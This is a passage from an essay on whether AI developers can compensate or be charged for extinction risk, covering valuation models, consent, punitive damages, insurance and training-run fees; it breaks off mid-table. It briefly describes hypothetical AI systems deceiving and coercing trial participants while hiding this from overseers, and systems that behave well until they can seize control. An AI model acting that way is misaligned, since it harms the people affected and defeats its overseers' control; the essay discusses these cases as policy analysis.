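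Some later pledges could pay out sooner. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received about a quarter of the company and announced a $25 billion commitment, initially for health research and protection against harms from AI. The foundation can spend money before any catastrophe, although a drug development grant may take ten years to help a patient. It also received the right to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. Nothing from those shares can reach anyone before 2040, so any benefit from them depends on people surviving until then.

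In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that he and his co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, but he did not say when. Anything they give in the next year or two could help people before an extinction, but whatever they keep until old age will help only if humanity survives that long.

### When the payers are at risk too

Even compensation paid in advance is limited when a risk threatens the whole world, because everyone who pays is also in danger. A tunnel builder, by contrast, can compensate its workers with money from motorists, who face none of the risk of digging the tunnel.

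Suppose that a hundred people live on an island, and one of them owns a laboratory that might kill them all. Each of them, including the owner, would accept the risk in return for benefits worth $1,000, so compensating everyone would take $100,000. If the laboratory earns only $60,000 before the danger arrives, no way of dividing the money will compensate everyone. The owner could add $39,000 from her savings so that the other ninety-nine get $1,000 each, but she would then be poorer and still face the risk. Redistributing existing wealth can compensate some islanders at the expense of others, but it can't compensate everyone because it doesn't increase the island's total wealth.

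Price changes make the problem worse when compensation is paid on a large scale. In his lecture, Broome cites a result that Robin Boadway published in 1974. Economists calculate compensation using the prices that hold before it is paid, but the payments themselves change prices, so a sum that looked sufficient may not be enough. If a developer sent a large cheque to everyone on Earth next month, the world would have no more houses, doctors or aeroplane seats than before, and people would use much of the money to bid against each other for them.

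To make everyone better off at the same time, somebody has to produce more of what people want, such as medical treatments, cheap electricity or a shorter working week. AI developers may well be able to supply some of these, but they would have to do it before the danger arrived. If the same systems bring both the benefits and the danger, people will already be running the risk while they wait for compensation.

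## How much would people have to be paid?

Even if payment in advance can compensate people for a risk of extinction, the payment has to be large enough. Economists usually price fatal risks with the value of a statistical life, which is the money people trade for a small change in their risk of death, divided by the size of that change. Suppose roofers earn $1,000 a year more than similar workers on the ground, and one roofer in 10,000 dies in a fall each year. Dividing $1,000 by 1/10,000 gives $10 million. That is the total extra pay 10,000 roofers receive each year for a risk that kills, on average, one of them, not a sum for which any one roofer has agreed to die.

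US government agencies use values of about $10 million or more when they write safety rules. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies that figure to AI. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, each American's share of the risk comes to:

1% × $10 million = $100,000

A payment of $100,000 per person is more than a year of US output per head, which is about $85,000. But it is a single payment for a risk to all the years a person has left, and spread over 40 years it comes to $2,500 a year.

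At $100,000 each, eight billion people would need $800 trillion, or about seven years of the world's output. This total is too high, because poorer people generally accept less money for the same risk. Other estimates are lower. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the cost of human extinction at $543.5 trillion. This is the average of Richard Posner's estimate of $600 trillion, which assumes that a life is worth $50,000, and the world's total wealth of $487 trillion. Divided among eight billion people, it comes to about $68,000 each, or $680 per person for a 1 per cent risk. The world's wealth is a poor guide to what people would accept, however, because it includes things such as houses, land and machines but not the lives of the people who use them.

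### Paying to avoid a risk, and being paid to accept it

Jones describes the $100,000 as a willingness to pay, which is the amount someone would give up to remove an existing 1 per cent risk. But a developer that creates a new risk needs to know the smallest sum people would accept to bear it. Nozick's condition for full compensation requires this second sum, because it compares people with how well off they would have been if the developer had done nothing.

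People may demand much more money to give up safety than they would pay to get it. Their wealth limits what they can pay, but not what they can demand. Each dollar they spend also hurts more than the last, while each extra dollar they receive is worth less to them.

For tiny risks the two sums are nearly equal, and people often treat them as one number. For large risks neither is a simple multiple of the value of a statistical life. As Broome pointed out, the payment people would require rises faster than the risk. If it rose in proportion, people would accept $5 million for a 50 per cent chance of death and $10 million for certain death, but hardly anyone would accept $10 million to die today.

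### The largest risk that money can cover

How much faster depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people who already have plenty. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a standard formula for this. If c is what a person consumes in a year, her well-being in that year is:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, economists replace the last term with the logarithm of c. The constant ū has to be large enough to make life better than death, to which Jones assigns zero utility.

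He chooses ū to fit the value of a statistical life. Ten million dollars for someone with 40 years to live is $250,000 a year, and he puts average US consumption at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If present consumption counts as 1 and γ is 2, the formula becomes:

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

An average American now has a well-being of 6. More money can bring her closer to 7, but no amount will get her there.

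Now suppose that a single event will kill everyone with probability p, and that if it doesn't, everyone will consume c each year from then on. The payment is just enough when:

(1 − p) × u(c) = u(1)

With γ at 2, this means 7 − 1/c must equal 6/(1 − p). The table gives the consumption people would need for the rest of their lives, as a multiple of their current consumption. These are calculations from Jones's parameters, not results he reports.

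| Risk of extinction | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.062 | 1.065 | 1.067 |
| 5% | 1.37 | 1.46 | 1.65 |
| 10% | 1.95 | 3 | No sum is enough |
| 14% | 2.66 | 43 | No sum is enough |
| One in three | 20 | No sum is enough | No sum is enough |

For a 1 per cent risk, γ hardly matters. People need about 6.5 per cent more consumption permanently, which for an average American is $2,600 a year, or just over $100,000 over 40 years. This is close to $10 million multiplied by the risk. For a 10 per cent risk, multiplication gives $1 million, but with γ at 2 people need three times their present consumption, an extra $3.2 million over 40 years. At 14 per cent, the formula gives about $67 million, compared with $1.4 million from multiplication.

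Above one in seven, no sum is enough when γ is 2, because 6/(1 − p) is then more than 7 and money can never add more than 1 to her present well-being of 6. If γ is more than 1 and a year of life is worth v years of consumption, the ceiling is:

1 / (1 + (γ − 1)v)

With v at 6 and γ at 3, the highest extinction risk people would accept, however much they were paid, is 1/13, or just under 8 per cent. With log utility there is no such ceiling, because well-being rises without limit as people get richer. People would then accept a one-in-three risk of extinction if their consumption rose to about twenty times its present level, and an even chance if it rose to about four hundred times.

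Under the same formula, people can demand far more to accept a risk than they would pay to remove it. With γ at 2, people already facing a 10 per cent risk would give up at most 37.5 per cent of their consumption to remove it, while people who were safe would need 200 per cent more consumption to accept it. For a 1 per cent risk, the figures are 5.7 and 6.5 per cent.

The calculation so far assumes that people's standard of living would stay the same if nobody built the AI system. They would probably get richer anyway, so a payment would improve their lives less and they would lose more by going extinct. If consumption would have grown by 2 per cent a year without AI, Jones finds that even infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of at most 7.1 per cent when γ is 2, and 2.6 per cent when γ is 3.

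Caring about future generations also lowers the ceilings. In his 2025 paper, Jones adds one future generation, the same size as the present one, and counts each new life as worth twice the remaining life of an average American alive today. This triples the value that extinction would destroy and raises the optimal share of output spent on safety in his model from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent a year. In the calculation here, the same change raises the value at stake from 6 to 18. A payment that benefits only people now alive can still add no more than 1, so the ceiling with γ at 2 drops from 1/7 to 1/19 (about 5 per cent). It would drop less if later generations shared in the payment.

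The formula fits an average American but gives absurd results for very poor people. With γ at 2, well-being falls to zero at a seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. A large part of the world's population lives on less, and few of these people would say that being alive is no better than being dead. Jones uses the formula for the more modest claim that poor people would take bigger gambles for a higher standard of living than rich people would. Someone who consumes half the US average could be compensated for risks of up to 2/7, and someone who consumes twice the average only for risks of up to 1/14. At a risk of 10 per cent, a developer could therefore fully compensate the poorer person but not the richer one, however much it paid.

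### How much risk would a planner accept?

Jones himself asks how much risk a planner would take to maximize people's expected well-being. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance of ending the world each year it runs. The planner decides how long to run it. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to another 10 per cent of consumption. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because another year's growth is then no longer worth the risk.

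With log utility, getting from six to ten takes 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance that everyone dies along the way is 33 per cent. With γ at 2, it takes only four and a half years, consumption rises by 57 per cent and the total risk of extinction is 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the planner never switches the AI on, even with log utility. Jones says he made up the two yearly risks to illustrate how sensitive the answer is.

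Everyone in this model gets more than the least they would accept. With log utility, people would accept a 33 per cent risk of extinction for as little as about twenty times their present consumption, and they get 55 times. With γ at 2, they would accept a 4 per cent risk for as little as about 38 per cent more consumption, and they get 57 per cent more. The planner stops when extending the run would start to reduce people's gains, well before those gains run out.

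In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) arrive at a far lower figure. They consider an AI system that takes over the economy and either kills everyone at once or raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year. With a discount rate of 3 per cent (each year counts for about 3 per cent less than the one before) and γ at 1.5, their planner would accept the takeover only if the risk of extinction were below 0.28 per cent. With log utility instead, the limit is 45 per cent.

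Growiec and Prettner's limit with γ at 1.5 is much lower than Jones's 4 per cent with γ at 2, which is surprising because a lower γ should make people more willing to gamble. The difference comes mainly from the value they give to being alive. Jones fits this value to the prices people put on small risks. Growiec and Prettner instead measure consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, and assume that life at that minimum is worth nothing. Their published results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the minimum. If an average person consumes $47,000 a year, someone could survive on one dollar a year.

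This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. At the US consumption level Jones uses, that is about $17 million, more than the $10 million he assumes for an average American's whole remaining life. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model, and everything else stayed the same, the limit would be about 16 per cent. The 0.28 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how people value their own lives.

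It might still suit someone who minds extinction much more than her own death. Growiec and Prettner suggest that humanity should be more cautious about extinction than individuals are about dying, because new births make up for scattered deaths but could not make up for everyone dying. Their model does not include this directly, though, and they warn that applying a standard utility function to extinction is "uncharted territory". Jones also acknowledges that many people would disagree with his planner, who treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population.

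Nobody has observed people accepting money for a known risk of extinction, so the evidence on γ comes from other choices. Growiec and Prettner think that most studies of individuals put it above 1. This is a good reason to doubt the very high limits that log utility allows, but we still cannot say from it whether the limit is 3 or 25 per cent.

### Payment in years of life

AI might compensate people with longer lives as well as money, if it cured cancer and slowed ageing. Jones points out that extra years are "in the same units" as the risk of death. Unlike a second car, a second decade of healthy life may also be worth nearly as much as the first.

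Suppose AI halves the yearly chance of dying from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and consumption grows by 10 per cent a year instead of 2. For the faster growth alone, Jones's planner would accept a one-off risk of extinction of up to 4.9 per cent with γ at 2, or 1.9 per cent with γ at 3. With the medical gains as well, the limits rise to 29 and 26.5 per cent. Most of the increase comes from the extra years of life. At Jones's effective discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the lower death rate raises the value of the future from 50 years of well-being to about 67, so someone could accept a 25 per cent risk of extinction and still expect 50.

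When Jones lowers the discount rate, so that distant years count for more, the planner accepts risks above 90 per cent for the same medical gains. The benefits that outweigh such a large risk could not all be compensation to people now alive. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower death rates also make later populations larger, and the planner counts the well-being of the additional people. People now alive gain nothing from a larger population in 2300 unless they want one.

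The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long been known for arguing that extinction is terrible because it would prevent an enormous number of future people from existing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he sets those people aside and considers only the interests of people already alive. He writes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that everyone now living will die within decades unless medicine changes greatly. He therefore compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

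In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, it gives everyone the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country for as long as they live. At about 0.07 per cent a year, this means an average of some 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

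This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If successful AI added only 20 years to the 40 years people already have, the limit would be 33 per cent, according to a table in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If all 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure depends on people valuing the thousandth year of their lives as much as the next one. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to decide whether they live twice as long or die at once, though the simple model treats this as an even bet. His correction for this, a fairly mild one from health economics, would by itself lower the limit only to about 93 per cent. Discounting future years at 3 per cent a year lowers it more, to about 44 per cent, and the two corrections together lower it to about 35 per cent.

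The model also assumes that people must choose between superintelligence now and no superintelligence. Bostrom's later models let them wait while researchers make it safer. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months without discounting and 2.6 years with a 3 per cent discount rate. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the delays are 9.4 and 11.3 years. Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours getting to that point quickly and then pausing before full deployment. He denies that his analysis supports any particular policy, partly because governments might carry out a pause badly.

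These results are about whether superintelligence would be good for people, not whether a developer has compensated them. Longer lives compensate only the people who receive them. If a company charges so much for a life-extending treatment that patients are barely better off buying it, it has given them almost nothing in return for the risk.

### Whose life gets longer?

The heart patient faces both the disease and the surgery, but the balance of risks and benefits from superintelligence would differ greatly from person to person. Bostrom agrees that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want it sooner than people who are young and comfortable.

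In Bostrom's model, the risk worth accepting for an earlier launch varies widely between people. Suppose a developer could launch now at some risk, or wait ten years and launch safely. A man of eighty with a 6 per cent chance of dying each year has only a 55 per cent chance of living until the later launch. Counting only years of life, he should accept a risk of up to about 45 per cent to launch now. For a person with the model's average death rate, the limit is about 21 per cent. A healthy twenty-year-old already has the low death rate that a successful launch is supposed to provide, so she loses practically no years of life by waiting. Longer life therefore cannot compensate her for any significant extra risk of launching now.

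Bostrom responds to this conflict by asking who is worse off. If society should give extra weight to the worst off, and old and sick people are worse off because they have less time left, their interests favour an earlier launch. He considers the opposing view that people who reach seventy have had a full life and gain little from more years. He thinks extra years are unattractive in old age mostly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

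This may be a good way for a planner to decide between the old man and the young woman, but his longer life compensates her only if she cares enough about him. Bostrom expects the effects of such feelings roughly to cancel out, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. Even if the effects cancel out on average, they might not for a young woman whose grandparents are all dead.

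### Would people agree to the price?

The mathematician Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent". He thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would, in his view, amount to a ban, which he considers a bit too strict.

Consent also matters to the price, because the models' prices are only estimates of what people would accept. Häggström doubts that these estimates are anywhere near right. He imagines asking ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for the prospect of living to a thousand, and he expects most of them to reject even 1 per cent. This is a guess, and people might answer differently if they had time to think or a fatal diagnosis. But if he is right about how they would answer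 after careful thought, the models' estimates are far too low.

A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes the related objection that, in the surgery analogy, a social planner decides about the operation and the patient's preferences play no part. Bostrom replies that a patient presumably makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks, and that whoever ought to decide about AI can use his analysis in the same way. He adds that the actual decision will probably not come from the most legitimate process, so it is worth knowing how to nudge it.

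This reply defends the analysis as advice, but it doesn't make the answer a price that anyone has accepted, and the person who follows the advice may not be typical. Growiec and Prettner worry that the decision will fall to a few political leaders and company executives who seem unusually willing to risk extinction. An executive might sincerely consider longer life a fair exchange for a 10 per cent risk, but that isn't evidence that a bus driver in Lima would. A vote would provide better evidence, though even a large majority in favour wouldn't show what, if anything, the people who voted against would have accepted.

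### Caring about those who come later

Bostrom's critics also object that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. One critic mentions wanting their children to be happy, wanting the world not to end and wanting to live in a world they can understand. Häggström says he cares about future generations, and he accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown reckless conclusions by presenting them as mere calculations.

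In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he would not, all things considered, endorse looking only at the interests of existing people. He sees this as one element of a more plausible view and thinks such elements are useful to study separately. He says that his paper covers people's concern for their living children, and that AI might help people understand the world better. But he concedes that he has put off discussing the wish for the world not to end until a future paper, which he may never write.

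Another critic objects that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might well have died out long ago. Bostrom answers that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than as if they weighed all possible future people equally. He points out that they spend much less on preventing climate change and managing nuclear waste than on services for people now alive. The critic accepts that people care less about the future than about the present, but thinks this is very different from not minding extinction so long as everyone now alive is happy.

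The size of the payment depends on how much people care about human extinction, since it must make up for everything they stand to lose, including their hopes for other people. The evidence on how much they care is mixed. A commenter on Bostrom's side of the argument notes that birth rates are falling around the world, and cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked directly did not find extinction uniquely bad. But people may have fewer children for many reasons, and someone can think that extinction is not uniquely bad and still mind it a great deal.

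Even moderate concern for posterity changes Bostrom's simplest result. Suppose a woman cares about the survival of humanity as much as she would care about living another 1,400 years, and believes that humanity would survive without superintelligence. The highest risk that longer life could compensate her for then falls from about 97 per cent to about 49. If she cares ten times as much, it falls to about 9 per cent. Bostrom could reply that humanity also faces wars and pandemics that superintelligence might prevent, and the more she fears those, the more risk from AI she could reasonably accept.

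## Can developers be made to pay before a catastrophe happens?

Calculating how much people should receive for bearing a risk does not make a developer pay that amount. The usual way to make companies pay for the dangers they create is tort law, which lets people sue over accidents and other private wrongs. A successful lawsuit compensates the victim, and the expense to the defendant gives other companies a reason to be careful.

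Although no payment can reach anyone after extinction, the law might still deter developers from risking it by collecting from them beforehand. Deterrence depends on how much a developer expects to pay, regardless of who receives the money. A fine paid to the treasury, for example, can deter careless driving even though it doesn't compensate injured pedestrians.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a debtor judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court would order. Suppose a company has $20 billion in assets, and a fault in its software could do either $20 billion or $200 billion of damage. The company would lose everything either way, so it would save no money by taking a precaution that reduced the damage from $200 billion to $20 billion.

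*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites strong evidence of this effect from environmental accidents. Trout then asks whether it applies to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. He considers a bill of $20 billion, about the most cover any company can buy from commercial insurers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive that bill, but Trout thinks it would probably bankrupt most AI start-ups, with Anthropic a possible exception.

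Catastrophes can cost far more than $20 billion. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and no company could pay for an AI disaster on that scale. Still, the victims of such a disaster could divide up whatever the company owned, and the government could add to it. After extinction, nobody would be left to sue, so the company would pay nothing. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that governments are judgment-proof against such risks too.

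The people who run the company would also die, which gives them some reason to be careful, but not nearly enough. In his interview with AXRP, Weil imagines a company with an even chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. If a life is worth $10 million, the figure US agencies use for small risks, an executive's own share of this risk comes to $10. Everyone's share together comes to:

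1/1,000,000 × 8 billion people × $10 million = $80 billion

The company can expect to make $50 billion, so the gamble is good for the company, but it is bad for the world unless other people gain at least $30 billion from it.

### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Weil proposes to collect this money through lawsuits over smaller accidents, while courts still exist to award it. Punitive damages are money a court adds to a victim's compensation, usually because the defendant behaved outrageously. Weil would use them to charge developers for catastrophes that could have happened but did not.

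Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm and receive $10 million in total compensation. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for, with average damage of $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so the participants also receive $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million each.

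The calculation has four steps:

1. The court establishes that the developer is liable. Weil favours strict liability, under which the victims need not prove carelessness, because nobody yet knows which precautions would make such a system safe.
2. The jury estimates N, the expected harm from all the catastrophes that would have been too large to pay for.
3. It divides N among the victims in proportion to the harm each has suffered.
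4. It adjusts each share according to how far preventing that victim's injury would also have reduced the larger risk.

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, writes a victim's share as:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

C_P is the victim's own compensation, and C_T is all the harm from the system that the developer could pay for. E_P is an elasticity that measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when precautions reduce the victim's expected harm. It is 1 if precautions that halve the victim's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 per cent. E_A is the average elasticity across all the injuries.

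Suppose deception injured fifty of the participants and an arithmetic error in the doses injured the other fifty. Preventing the deception has an elasticity of 1, and preventing the error has an elasticity of 0.2, so the average is 0.6. Each deceived participant gets about $33 million in punitive damages, and each of the others gets about $7 million. The total is still $2 billion, but most of it is now owed for the deception, which is the kind of failure that could have led to something much worse.

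N is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests testing a system for each route to catastrophe, to estimate how likely it is to be able to take that route and how likely it would be to take it if it could. Adding up the results gives a minimum, since there may be routes nobody has tested. The jury has to use what a reasonable developer would have known at the time of training or deployment, because by the time of the trial the system will probably be off the market and the danger gone.

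### An $8 trillion award

The executive's gamble shows what happens when the risk is extinction. N is $80 billion, even though this counts only people now alive. But the developer pays only if the system has a survivable accident that leads to a lawsuit. If the chance of such an accident is 1 per cent, the award has to be a hundred times as large for the developer to expect to pay $80 billion:

$80 billion / 0.01 = $8 trillion

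No firm can pay that. It is about 7 per cent of what the whole world produces in a year.

Weil's formula makes this adjustment if C_T is the harm a reasonable person would have expected before deployment, since a 1 per cent chance of an accident makes C_T a hundredth of the harm the accident does. But he also describes C_T as the harm the system has actually done, and he makes no adjustment in the clinical trial example. Without the adjustment, the award would be $80 billion, and a developer with a 1 per cent chance of paying it would expect to pay only $800 million.

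In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil acknowledges that punitive damages can cover only so much. They can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum if there are 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, but only ten times that sum if there are ten. The extinction example has 10,000 warning accidents for every extinction, so if the largest insurable sum is $20 billion, punitive damages could cover a harm of $200 trillion. The deaths of eight billion people, at $10 million each, come to 400 times that. In his original paper, Weil assumed that insurers might one day cover $1 trillion, but even with awards of that size, the developer would expect to pay only an eighth of the $80 billion.

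The proposal works better for smaller catastrophes. Weil also mentions a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the chance of a warning accident were 1 per cent, the award would be $100 billion, which a few of the largest companies could perhaps pay.

Existing penalties are far smaller. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require AI developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The fines are meant to punish companies for breaking the rules, not to price the risk of extinction. A $1 million fine would match the expected loss only if the chance of extinction were about one in 80 billion.

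### Objections and replies

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. They also hold that the constitutional guarantee of due process limits how far these damages can exceed a victim's compensation. The ratio is 200 to 1 in the clinical trial, and an $8 trillion award for the same injuries would raise it to 800,000 to 1. Weil replies that the main reason for punitive damages is that compensation alone sometimes deters too little, which can be true without any malice. He told AXRP that courts should accept this argument but probably won't, since they ignored a similar one from two much more prestigious scholars, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell. He thinks legislation is more likely to work, and that it could ease the due process problem by giving companies advance notice.

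A harder problem is that there may be no warning accident. A capable system that aimed to take control might behave well until it was sure of succeeding. Weil agrees that his proposal would then deter too little, and would consider requiring government approval of AI systems, much as regulators approve drugs. But he thinks some dangerous systems will reveal themselves early, because they pursue only a narrow goal or because they try to take over and fail. He adds that his proposal can deter developers even without such an accident, as long as they expect that one is likely. This is a good reply for catastrophes of moderate size, but it is weaker for the $80 billion risk. A developer that could pay at most $20 billion would face only a quarter of that expected loss, even if it were certain to have one accident.

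Developers might also prevent warning accidents without reducing the danger. For instance, they could train a system not to tell the small lies that lead to lawsuits, without changing whatever might make it seize power. Weil worries about this too, but his formula offers some protection. If a developer cuts the chance of a warning accident from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and leaves the extinction risk as it was, the award rises from $8 trillion to $80 trillion, and the expected payment stays the same.

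That protection depends on the developer's ability to pay. If a company can pay at most $20 billion, making the accident ten times rarer cuts its expected payment from $200 million to $20 million. So when the risk is extinction, suppressing the warnings would still save the company money. Weil also concedes that a developer could escape all punitive damages by eliminating every accident small enough for it to pay for.

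In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from investigating their own risks and disclosing what they find. Under Weil's proposal, a worrying test result could become a plaintiff's best evidence for a high N. Weil would judge developers by what they should have known as well as what they knew, but a jury may struggle to determine what a test nobody ran would have found. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government or neutral experts must check that developers are looking for dangers properly.

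Trout doubts that punitive damages would send developers a clear enough signal, because courts' estimates of the risk would vary widely and a company might consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety research. Weil replies that juries only have to be right on average, because a developer deciding whether to take a risk cares about the payment it expects. He also points out that every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury can at least study a failure that has already happened.

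### Hanson's multiplier

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a charge that does not require anyone to estimate the probability of extinction. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson, in *Foom Liability*, lists eight features of that scenario and would make damages grow with each one that contributed to a smaller accident:

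D = (M + H) × Fⁿ

Lawmakers would choose M, which is above zero, and F, which is above one. H is the harm to the victims, and n is the number of these features: self-improvement, agency, a wide range of tasks, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, a great change in values, fighting the owner for control, and stealing property.

Suppose M is $10 million and F is 3. If agency, deception and a wide range of tasks contributed to the $10 million of harm in the clinical trial, the damages would be $540 million. If all eight features contributed, the damages would be about $131 billion.

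Counting features looks easier than estimating N, but Weil told AXRP that it would still leave juries a lot of discretion, since a system can be more or less self-improving. He also sees no good reason to weight every feature equally. Like Weil's charge, Hanson's depends on warning accidents and is limited by what companies can pay, so Hanson would require developers to carry insurance.

### Insurance

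An insurance requirement makes a company start paying before any accident. The insurer charges the company a yearly premium based on what it expects to pay out, and lowers the premium if the company becomes safer. A company that would owe nothing after an accident has nothing to insure, so the requirement works only alongside liability, as Weil and Arnold (2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*) told a group advising California on AI policy.

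Premiums will hardly reflect the risk of extinction. A one-in-a-million chance of paying out a $20 billion policy would cost an insurer $20,000 on average, but after extinction nobody would be left to file a claim. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, accepts that insurers will price only the "insurable layer" of risk because they, like developers, could not pay damages for the most extreme harms. He still supports an insurance requirement because many precautions, such as guarding against theft of the model, containing it during tests and monitoring what it does, reduce both insurable and uninsurable risks. Trout relies on the same overlap, which is plausible for accidents caused by weak security but less so for a system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped.

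Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections and pricing outweigh this effect. He would require cover only for catastrophes and would encourage a single specialised insurer, preferably one that the developers owned jointly. This insurer could fund safety research that no developer would pay for alone, since competitors would benefit too. He would not let a developer insure itself through its own subsidiary.

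Investors could provide more money than insurers alone. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes. Investors put money into a fund, and the developer pays them 10 to 14 per cent a year. If a disaster meets the bond's conditions, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Reti and Weil expect the first bonds to raise only $350 million to $500 million. Investors would also have little reason to charge extra for the risk of extinction, since they would have no use for the money if everyone died.

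### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem in 1957, when private companies wanted to build nuclear power stations but could not get enough insurance. The Price-Anderson Act required them to carry insurance and capped their liability. After a serious accident at any reactor, the operators of all the others have to contribute to the compensation.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would adapt this arrangement to AI. Developers would be liable whether or not they had been careless, and victims could not sue anyone else. The law would require developers to carry insurance and would cap each developer's liability at much more than the developer could pay from its own assets. Trout thinks that a cap far above $200 billion would lead developers to build less without making them more careful.

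Friedman takes up the idea of shared payments, under which an AI company's rivals would pay for any damage it couldn't cover, with the riskier ones paying more. This would bring in more money for victims and give the companies a reason to watch one another. Weil now supports shared liability for very large disasters, but he rejects the nuclear cap. He thinks a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate people, because it exempts companies from the damage the law most needs to deter.

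Even without a cap, pooling would not help with extinction, because no other companies would survive to contribute and no victims would survive to be compensated.

### A fee for each training run

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort. It would promise to cover disasters too large for private insurers and charge developers a risk-based fee each time they trained a very large model. The promise would be worthless after extinction, but developers would already have paid the fee. For extinction risk, the fee is a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity is expected to do to others.

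For the one-in-a-million system, the fee would be $80 billion. On average this costs the same as a 1 per cent chance of an $8 trillion award, but the developer would have to pay it before training. A developer can take the risk even if it could never pay a court's award, but it couldn't train the system without paying the fee. The fee also doesn't depend on warning accidents, so a developer couldn't reduce it by suppressing them.

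The government has to set the fee by estimating the risk before anything has gone wrong. If it charges $80 billion based on a risk of one in a million, but the true risk is one in 100,000, the fee is ten times too low. Fees also have to depend on what developers do. The nuclear scheme charged each plant according to its maximum power, so running a plant more carefully didn't reduce its owner's fee.

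Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and predicts what the others will say, and estimates that are more common than the experts predicted earn the most. For example, if 30 per cent of the experts say one in a million, but they had predicted on average that only 20 per cent would, those who gave that answer get a bonus. In theory, experts who expect most of the others to be honest will earn the most by being honest too. Developers would still want to understate their own risks, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

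Weil prefers liability to a tax. He told AXRP that a tax suits carbon dioxide because every tonne does the same damage, whereas two AI systems of the same size can pose very different dangers. If officials could measure that danger in advance, he says, they could simply decide whether to allow each system. He expects to learn more about the danger once a system has failed. Relying on that later evidence is reasonable for most harms, but for extinction it helps only if a survivable failure comes first.

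### Who would get the money?

Weil, Hanson and Trout designed their schemes mainly to deter, and the money would go to quite different people:

| Scheme | Who receives the money | Effect on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weil's punitive damages | People hurt in a survivable accident | Deters, up to the amount the developer can pay |
| Hanson's multiplier | Accident victims and a wider group | Deters within the same limit; could compensate people for the risk if the group included everyone |
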